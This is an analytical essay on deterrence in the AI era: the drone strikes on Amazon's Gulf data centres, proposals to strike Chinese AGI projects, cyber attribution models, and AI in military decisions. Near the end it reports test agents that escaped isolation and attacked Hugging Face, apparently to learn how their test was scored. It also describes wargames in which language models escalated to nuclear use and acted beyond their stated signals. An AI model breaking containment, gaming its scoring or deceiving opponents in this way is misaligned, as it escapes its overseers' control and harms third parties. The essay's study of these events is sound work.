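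Iran launched the wider barrage in retaliation for the killing of Khamenei, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon was less clear at first. B360's *Drones hit Amazon data centres, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) mentions stray weapons and collateral damage in several Gulf cities. But Tom's Hardware reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, and direct hits on two of the company's sites make an accident less likely. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. One possible military reason for targeting Amazon is that the American armed forces use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude.

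Tom's Hardware reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. The attack showed that Iran was willing to hit American commercial property in neighbouring states. But Iran had just lost its leader in a war that was already under way, and a fairly cautious government in that position might have done the same. The attack is therefore weak evidence that Iran, or anyone else, would bomb a data centre in peacetime.

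It is stronger evidence about capability. Data centres are large, fixed buildings that depend on a steady supply of power, and a few drones disabled two of them in a country with modern air defences. This raises *c* in the inequality for any state that threatens data centres with drones or missiles, at least if the threatened data centres are as exposed as these two were.

The damage was serious for local customers but did not deny the United States anything essential, since AWS has data centres on several continents and customers could move their work. There is no public evidence that the attack led the United States or Israel to hold back. Companies planning data centres in the Gulf have a new reason to hesitate, but investors are far easier to deter than a government at war.

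### Preparing to attack a Chinese project

Some American analysts now want Washington to prepare for attacks on a much stronger opponent. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do if China were about to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. American companies currently lead by some months, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough.

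The options in the report range from diplomacy and stealing the technology to sabotage and military strikes. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction arranges similar steps into an escalation ladder. Sabotage could mean infiltrating a site or attacking it through computer networks. Stokes writes that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The final option would be missile and bomb attacks, which could include preventive strikes before China had AGI. Stokes says this option would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

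The report asks the government to study whether such measures are feasible and to hold an exercise on intervening against a Chinese project, though TechRadar's headline makes this sound like a call to bomb China. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit, with which weapons, and how likely a general war would be. Stokes also said at an event in September that the Pentagon and the NSA should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify acting.

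TechRadar treats Iran's attack on Amazon as evidence that bombing data centres works, and says it knocked American military capabilities offline. The American military has not disclosed whether the damage affected its operations, so that claim is unconfirmed. Even if it is true, a temporary loss of service would fall far short of stopping a national AI project.

Hartung said that bombing China's data centres could start "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called it the height of recklessness to attack them over what China might do with them in future. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, made the same point about nuclear weapons. It said China "will not let this fantasy succeed" but did not specify a response. It also stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington. However, a think tank's report does not commit the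 government to anything, so it should do little to change China's estimate of American willingness.

The American record doesn't settle whether the United States would attack China either. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but a president who was willing to do that might still refuse to bomb China, which, unlike Iran, can destroy American cities. By the standards of the earlier table, the two cases are at best somewhat similar, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to look at present power and interests, as Press thinks leaders usually do.

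Stokes's hope for cyberattacks has slightly more support, because Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and Stuxnet only slowed a programme that had years to recover. Chinese leaders who believed they were months from AGI would lose far more from a delay of the same length. They could also retaliate against American data centres, by the same covert means or with missiles.

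## Red lines and attribution in software attacks

The threat of punishment deters a challenger only if it expects the defender to recognise the offence and identify who committed it. A missile strike on a data centre is plainly an attack, and radar can usually show where the missile came from. Software that damages the same building may look like a technical fault, and engineers who find the cause still have to infer who sent it. A challenger that expects its act to pass as something minor, or someone else to be blamed, has little to fear even from a capable and determined defender.

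### Which acts cross the line?

A red line is the act or threshold said to trigger the threatened response. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that credible deterrence in cyberspace requires governments to clarify such lines and punish violations. President Biden tried to draw one in June 2021, when he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits. The list did not specify how much damage would cross the line, or whether entering a system only to look around would.

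The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", and governments have mostly reserved that term for cyber operations with effects like those of conventional weapons. Schneider (2018) points out in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* that the great majority of cyber operations gather information instead. Governments can hardly threaten war over spying they do themselves. After hackers stole the personnel records of more than 20 million Americans, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that the United States would have done the same given the chance.

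Damage can also build up through intrusions that are each too small to justify retaliation. Suppose each theft does the defender 1 unit of harm and retaliating would do it 3. An intruder can then do 20 units of harm in twenty thefts to a defender that would have retaliated against a single theft of that size. NATO's leaders tried to address this problem in 2021 by declaring that the cumulative impact of cyber activities might amount to an armed attack. They did not say how large the total would have to be, and they would still have to pick one fairly ordinary intrusion as the moment to respond.

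A precise red line shows a challenger how far it can safely go, while a vague one makes it easier for the defender to back down. Hurel and Mott, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, therefore recommend balancing ambiguity against credible signals. They pay particular attention to pre-positioning, or gaining access to a network now to disrupt it later. Spying requires much the same access, and Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham warn in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that a government in a crisis could mistake spying for attack preparations.

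### Who did it?

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three ways to get it wrong:

- **Detection failure:** the defender misses an attack. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers for the damage that Stuxnet did to its centrifuges.
- **Misidentification:** the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the Pentagon at first attributed intrusions into its computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
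- **False alarm:** the defender sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian intrusion to the FBI, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to run a test.

In the basic inequality, doubt about attribution has the same effect as doubt about capability. A small threat can't deter a challenger that thinks it has only a 50% chance of being identified, however resolute the defender is.

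Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution improves as the stakes rise. A company that loses a few files won't pay for a long investigation, but a government whose power grid has failed will use its spies, its allies and its best engineers. An ambitious operation also gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, because it needs more people, more preparation and more time inside the target's network. Retaliation is also more worthwhile after a serious attack. Lindsay therefore expected many anonymous attacks on low-value targets and few on high-value ones, so deterrence would fail often, but mostly where failure is bearable. An attacker that wants concessions also narrows the list of suspects, because its demands reveal what it cares about.

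Attribution can still come too late to help in a crisis. The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, which reached several federal agencies, in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service the following April. Identifying the attacker also doesn't show how much harm it intended, as *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* stresses. Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House later put at $10 billion. A government choosing a proportionate response had to decide whether to base it on the damage Russia intended or on all the damage the attack caused.

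### How one suspect shelters another

Lindsay's argument concerns a defender and one attacker at a time, whereas Baliga and colleagues model a defender that faces several potential attackers. Chance determines which of them, if any, gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a signal representing all its evidence, such as the choice of target, the servers' location and the code's style. It can retaliate against one or more suspects or do nothing.

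Facing retaliation costs an attacker 1. The defender gains *y* by punishing a guilty suspect and *y* − 1, which is a loss, by punishing an innocent one. If it puts the chance that a suspect is guilty at *β*, it will retaliate when

*β* > 1 − *y*

With a *y* of 25%, for example, it has to be more than 75% sure. A potential attacker that would gain *x* attacks when

***x* > (chance of retaliation if it attacks) − (chance of retaliation if nobody attacks)**

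The last term matters because it raises the problem of assurance again. A country that expects to be punished for things it has not done has less to lose by doing them.

The defender's estimate *β* depends on the evidence and on how often each suspect attacks. Suppose a clue fits two countries equally well. If both attack equally often, each is 50% likely to be guilty. If one doubles its attacks, its chance of being guilty rises to 67% and the other's falls to 33%. The quieter country is now less likely to face retaliation, so it has reason to attack more, although neither its aims nor the evidence has changed.

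Baliga and colleagues conclude that a state can't deter cyberattacks one rival at a time. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on Russia and China. In their model, this focus would encourage other attackers, whose activity would then make Russia and China less likely suspects.

Some attackers create this confusion on purpose. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. A reputation for hacking can even protect a country from retaliation. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software in a campaign called Titan Rain, which investigators traced to Chinese addresses. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's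 *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker. Anyone trying to mislead the Americans would have had good reason to use Chinese computers.

### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

In one example from the model, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce a signal that points to Israel. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to produce a signal that only Saudi attacks produce. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

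Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Working through the numbers shows how deterrence collapses:

1. A Saudi-looking attack used to prove Saudi guilt. The chance that Saudi Arabia is responsible is now only 38%, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Because more of the Israeli-looking attacks are now Saudi, the chance that Israel is responsible for one falls from 76% to 62%.
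4. Iran stops retaliating for those as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

More precise identification can also encourage attacks. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When suspicious activity comes from North Korean servers but lacks the snippet, the United States now has more reason to suspect a false alarm and is less willing to retaliate. With the paper's numbers, the discovery leads North Korea to attack at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

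These examples prove that better information can weaken deterrence, but not that it usually does. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks without becoming worse at telling the attackers apart. AI tools that detect more intrusions would meet that condition only if the additional intrusions were as easy to attribute as the rest. The model also assumes that a defender would want to retaliate if it were sure who had attacked, so it doesn't cover defenders who are sure but unwilling.

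In the model, a defender that can commit in advance should promise more retaliation after some signals but sometimes less after ambiguous ones. It should focus on the attackers that respond most to threats, who may not be the most aggressive.

The model also suggests that Lindsay's optimism depends on few states being able to carry out the most serious attacks. If only a few can black out a country, such an attack has few suspects, and none of them can easily shift suspicion onto the others. If AI gives many more groups that ability, as Krishnan expects, the attacks that Lindsay thought governments could deter will have more suspects.

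### What the record shows

No cyberattack has yet killed people on the scale of a major bombing. One of the most serious attacks on civilian infrastructure cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours in December 2015. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, by Pijpers and Arnold, contrasts the absence of a catastrophe with the millions of intrusions that target critical systems every day. A Cato Institute study of cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 found few attempts at a decisive attack, and found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them.

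Threats have not stopped spying or pre-positioning. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a conflict.

One explanation is that deterrence works against the most severe attacks. States that could cause a catastrophe expect the victim to find out and respond with military force, so they limit themselves to acts that will not provoke such a response. The wargame evidence from Booth and Reddie gives this some support. Players planning a cyber operation were as likely to drop it after a threat as those planning a conventional attack. But players made such threats much less often against cyber operations, apparently because they thought intrusions were inevitable.

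The other explanation is that catastrophic cyberattacks are difficult or unattractive. The attacker can't be sure that its program will work, and if it uses its access to cause damage, it will probably lose a good source of intelligence. Russia's war in Ukraine supports this explanation. Since 2022, fear of Ukrainian retaliation has given Russia little reason to hold back, yet its missiles and drones have done far more damage to the Ukrainian grid than its hackers have. Terrorists, who are hard to deter, have not caused a catastrophe through computer networks either.

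Volt Typhoon fits both accounts. China may have left its access unused because it feared the American response, or because a blackout in peacetime would gain it nothing. If technical difficulty has been the main restraint on attacks, AI models that find flaws and plan attacks will weaken it. If states have held back mainly because they fear retaliation, they may continue to do so even when attacks become easy, though a group with nothing to lose from retaliation may not.

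### Would the public support retaliation?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans judge an attack by its effects or by the means used. On the political science site Good Authority, they described their survey of almost 1,100 Americans recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. Each respondent read about an attack on American infrastructure. Schneider's slides list nine versions of an attack on a power plant, each combining one of three means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with one of three effects (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout).

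When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with air strikes depended on the means:

| Means of attack | Support for air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

If the respondents were divided evenly among the nine versions, about 120 read each. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks would then be only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. People recruited online for small payments may also differ from the wider public. Kreps and Schneider suggest that cyberattacks may frighten people less because they involve no visible bombs, or that respondents could not imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands. A later study, *Responding to Uncertainty*, still described the cause as unclear.

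Other surveys suggest the reluctance has limits. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found support for retaliating in kind, and for going further as deaths and economic damage increased. After SolarWinds, which was mainly espionage, more than 57% of 2,500 Americans preferred a non-offensive response, according to *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* in The National Interest.

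Public reluctance lowers *w* only if a challenger expects leaders to share that reluctance or give way to it. Kreps and Schneider report that officials in crisis wargames were more likely to ignore cyberattacks of any level than to answer them with military force. This restraint weakens deterrence, but it also makes a misattributed attack less likely to start a war.

This restraint may not hold in a severe crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times, by giving leaders an option short of violence, but become more dangerous when war seems near. There is little evidence about their effects when war seems near, because when the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* reviewed the research, no two nuclear-armed peers had used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis.

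### Persistent engagement

If threats can't stop everyday intrusions, a government can try to disrupt them directly. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett proposed this in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017). Fischerkeller considers deterrence unworkable between rivals in constant contact. In *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), he added that by holding back, the United States had lost ground to attackers who could hide their identities.

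Their alternative, persistent engagement, means operating continuously in and around an opponent's networks to find and expose its tools and disrupt its operations. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018. It requires neither a red line nor proof of who ordered an attack. In December 2023, for example, the FBI used a court order to remove Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of American routers that the group was using to hide its traffic. This made the group's work harder whether or not Chinese leaders felt threatened.

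The Cato Institute study criticised the new policy for risking inadvertent escalation, and recommended better protection with only limited cyber operations. An American team that enters a foreign network to watch for attacks may look to the network's owner as if it is preparing one. Success is also hard to measure, since constant activity by both sides could mean that the approach is working or that it isn't. Booth and Reddie's results suggest that governments that accept intrusions as inevitable may also give up threats that would have worked.

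The two approaches can coexist. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four ways to prevent harm: punishment, denial, entanglement (the attacker depends on what it would damage) and norms. Only punishment depends heavily on attribution. A government could therefore threaten force in response to the few attacks that would kill many people, and rely on defence and disruption for the rest.

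American policy now combines threats with disruption. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published on 6 March, promises not to "confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm", which is a threat of punishment. Johnson's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries* reports that the strategy also promises to "detect, confront, and defeat" adversaries before they breach American networks. The second promise is closer to persistent engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) calls the document a high-level outline and notes that the promised action plan did not appear with it.

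The administration also wants to give private companies new incentives to help disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The Congressional Research Service asks who would vet these companies, who would approve their targets and what liability they would bear. Their involvement could make attribution harder, because a foreign government that traced an intrusion to an American company would have to work out whether Washington had approved it.

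### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's incident report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

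Another OpenAI agent had opened files on an Australian government portal in June, and the incident became public in September. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that it raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts "without a political decision behind them". The teenagers of 1998 also acted without a political decision, but they chose to break into the Pentagon's computers, whereas no person chose Hugging Face as a target.

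Threatening AI agents directly would probably achieve little. Schelling's minimum standard for deterrence requires an opponent to hear a threat, understand it and control itself. An agent might meet all three conditions if someone put the warning in its instructions, but nobody knows what threatened loss would reliably restrain it. Blocking its access to outside networks is a surer way to stop it.

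The company did make a decision, which was how carefully to run the test. Suppose that better isolation would cost a developer 2 and cut the chance of a break-out from 10% to 2%. A penalty for each break-out will persuade the developer to pay for it if

0.08 × penalty > 2

so the penalty has to exceed 25, or 50 if investigators trace only half of all break-outs to their source. The developer's intentions don't enter the calculation. Courts already treat some dangers this way, as when the keeper of a wild animal has to pay for the harm it does however careful the keeper was. Liability can therefore replace intent as grounds for a penalty, but it works poorly if the damage exceeds what the company can pay or if a foreign victim can't enforce a judgment.

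Holding the developer's government responsible is harder. Finlay and Payne explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state is legally responsible only for acts the victim can attribute to it. A private company's conduct is generally attributable to a state that directed or controlled it, but there is no public evidence that Washington directed these agents.

International law also requires states not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other states, and this duty doesn't depend on who carried out the act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but concluded that it must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The duty applies more clearly to a government that ignores reports of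 dangerous tests than to one that learns of an attack at the same time as everyone else.

Biden relied on a similar idea in July 2021, when he told Putin that he expected Russia to act against criminal hackers operating from its territory even if the state had not sponsored them. Russia arrested members of the REvil group in January 2022. This is some evidence that a duty to control can influence a government, though Russia was also threatening Ukraine at the time and may have wanted to appear cooperative.

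Some strategists would go further and hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, caution that heavier retaliation is riskier when the defender may have misidentified the attacker. With AI agents, the defender may identify the right country but wrongly conclude that its government chose to attack. Punishing a government for accidents it tried to prevent gives it less reason to refrain from deliberate attacks.

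Excusing all accidents would be a mistake too, because attackers could pass off deliberate intrusions as accidents. Suppose a victim retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure that an intrusion was deliberate. If nine in ten intrusions from a country's AI laboratories are deliberate, the victim will retaliate. If accidents become nine times as common, the chance that any one intrusion was deliberate falls to 50%, and the victim will hold back.

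A duty to control avoids both problems if the penalty depends on what the government and the company did before and after the incident. The victim could ask whether they had required isolation and monitoring, how soon they reported the break-out and whether they handed over their records. Investigators would need access to the company's systems to check the answers, but a government that had used an AI agent as cover for a deliberate attack would have a strong reason to refuse them access.

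## Machines in the decision to threaten and to act

People normally have to recognise an attack, choose a response and order it to carry out a threat. Software can now do part of each task. A machine that responds automatically could make a threat more believable, but a country that complies also has to trust that the machine will not punish it by mistake.

### The automatic retaliator

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device, buried underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. This doomsday machine solves the problem of willingness because no president has to choose pointless revenge. An opponent that understood the machine would put *w*, its belief that the defender will act, at 100%. Kahn rejected the idea because nobody could control the machine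 once it was running, so a single error could kill everyone.

The nearest real equivalent is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. On most accounts, it followed these steps:

1. The system detected signs of a nuclear attack.
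2. It notified the Soviet General Staff and waited for a response.
3. If none came, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.
4. It fired communication rockets that transmitted the launch order.

On this description, people still took part in the decision. Perimeter also addressed a different doubt than Kahn's machine did, which was whether an order would get out if Moscow had been destroyed. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have deterred American leaders who had never heard of it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it restrained his own side, because leaders who were sure their side would retaliate had less reason to launch at the first warning.

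A false alarm in September 1983 showed the danger of removing people from the decision to retaliate. The Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, there is only about a 1% chance that the attack is real, so a machine that retaliated after every alarm would almost always be wrong.

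An error-prone machine could still deter. In the earlier large-threat example, a challenger that expects certain retaliation will hold back even if it sees a 30% chance that the machine will fire anyway, because the threshold rises only to 37%. But both countries then face a 30% risk of disaster, which also gives the challenger a reason to try to disable the machine first if it thinks it can.

Automation may make threats more believable. In 2025, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of Parliament and members of the public, and found that automated nuclear threats could be more credible than ordinary ones. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls this finding troubling for crisis stability because the extra credibility comes from giving up human control.

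### Autonomous forces in a wargame

Governments are more likely to automate ships and aircraft than nuclear retaliation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore how automated forces might affect a conventional conflict. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some changed the level to signal resolve, following the same logic as the unmanned blockade that Sacks imagined. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that players had not intended.

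In the game, crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits tripwire theory, since sinking a drone kills nobody. However, the researchers concluded that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. They did not treat these findings as contradictory, since an ally may care more about whether the United States is present than about whether anyone is on board.

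Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, if a captain slows his ship to avoid a clash, a system that has learned to track speed and distance might treat the ship as an easier target instead of recognising the gesture.

The researchers called their work exploratory. One game can show a way for a conflict to escalate, but not how often that would happen or whether human crews would have done better. The game also predates today's language models, which can at least read a diplomatic message, though they might not interpret it correctly in a crisis.

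### How experts respond to AI

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts to test how people react when they know AI is involved in a crisis.

In the first study, experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This caution could prevent a war over a false alarm, but it could also weaken deterrence, because a challenger might expect a government that relies on AI warnings to hesitate even when they are correct.

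The second experiment described an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. Experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if it had only human operators. A government that blames its software to defuse a crisis may therefore make it worse. The result is also relevant to accidental attacks by AI agents, where the victim must decide whether to excuse an act nobody ordered.

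These answers came from experts in one country, who were asked about hypothetical crises before language models became common office tools. The first finding also depends on decision-makers knowing that AI produced the intelligence, and according to CNN, American commanders did not know this in the spring of 2026.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with AI. American forces were watching for nuclear material at the time. CNN's story rested on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

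According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and sent the report up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

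Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* reports that neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, had issued a statement. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. Other outlets repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it. The incident is therefore a plausible and detailed allegation that the American government has neither confirmed nor denied.

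One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". A boarding could have led to fighting, but The Maritime Executive thought the almost certain result was a serious diplomatic incident. Sam Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the episode could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required many more decisions after the boarding, any of which could have stopped the escalation.

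If the account is true, the chatbot had no authority to act, and people made every decision. The experts' caution about AI could not help the commanders, because the report looked like any other. A second look saved them. They had time for it because a cargo ship moves slowly, whereas an officer who receives a missile warning may have only minutes.

China had also done nothing to provoke the operation. If American forces had boarded the ship, Chinese leaders would have had to work out whether the boarding was a mistake or a pretext. In the inequality, such errors raise *q*, the chance that a country suffers even if it complies.

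The problem may extend beyond one analyst. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that, according to several CNN sources, young analysts are especially likely to trust these tools too much. One source said the error was not an isolated case. Different parts of the government also use different tools, with no common standard for checking their output.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

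In that incident a language model supplied false information. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, studied what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. His February 2026 tournament used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

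On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then issued a signal, a public statement of what it intended to do, and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both players acted at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and each had a hidden score, so Payne could measure whether a model had done more or less than it announced.

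Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals in 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini's did in 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, which includes the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions went beyond what it had signaled. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When it faced a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games.

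Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Three players reached strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated its lesser actions.

News reports gave conflicting figures for nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats and signals. Payne's paper also gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, but Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%. These two figures may differ because one counts games and the other counts players.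 By Payne's rates for each model, 32 of the 42 players (76%) used tactical weapons, and a game counts as nuclear if either player did.

### Can credibility speed up escalation?

Payne argues that when two players believe each other's threats, both may escalate faster. He bases this mainly on the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model playing itself | How credible each side seemed | First nuclear step | Length of game |
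|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The nuclear step column probably includes alerts and threats as well as nuclear use. In the GPT-5.2 game, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in any of the 40 turns. Payne describes turn 4 of the Claude game as nuclear use, but on turn 5, before choosing a nuclear campaign, one player still wrote that both sides had "crossed into nuclear signaling territory".

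The argument makes sense if the players believe each other's threats of aggression but not each other's promises of restraint. In the large-threat example, a 10% chance of retaliation deters a challenger that feels safe holding back. If the challenger thinks it has an 80% chance of suffering the same loss even if it holds back, deterring it takes an 82% chance of retaliation. A reputation for carrying out threats can then encourage an early attack. GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in its games without a deadline, where its opponents believed its promises of restraint and took advantage of them.

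But the three games are weak evidence for this mechanism. Of the two pairs with high credibility, one escalated quickly and the other never used a nuclear weapon. The pair with low credibility took a nuclear step first. The scenarios also differed, since the Claude game was about a rising power challenging a declining one and the GPT-5.2 game was about an alliance dispute. With one game per model, nobody can separate the effects of credibility, scenario and model.

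The rules may explain some of the aggression too. The player that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that refused to make concessions may simply have been playing to win. Real leaders answer to allies, generals and voters, and they and their families could die in the war they start. More games would make the estimates for these models more precise, but would not show whether governments would behave the same way.

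Earlier studies also found escalation, though it varied widely. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a simulation in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models. According to Payne, several of them tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Jensen and colleagues put 400 geopolitical scenarios to seven models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

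*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) is the closest study to a replication of Payne's work, but it reached a different result. AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They set their own aims and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

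League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed two features of Payne's design at once, so they cannot say whether the models, their training data or the rules cause escalation. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out. Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's full tournament with the models that the three companies have since released.

The work is more useful for judging AI as an adviser than for predicting what states will do. If a changed instruction or a deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, a government can't assume that a model's advice will be as restrained in a crisis as it was in tests.

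### More time or less?

AI could help stabilize a crisis by helping officials detect false alarms and speeding up initial analysis. Lonergan points out that deterrence is more likely to fail when governments misunderstand each other, so better information about an opponent's forces and intentions should help. Horowitz adds that fear of AI errors might make leaders more careful about how they use both algorithms and people.

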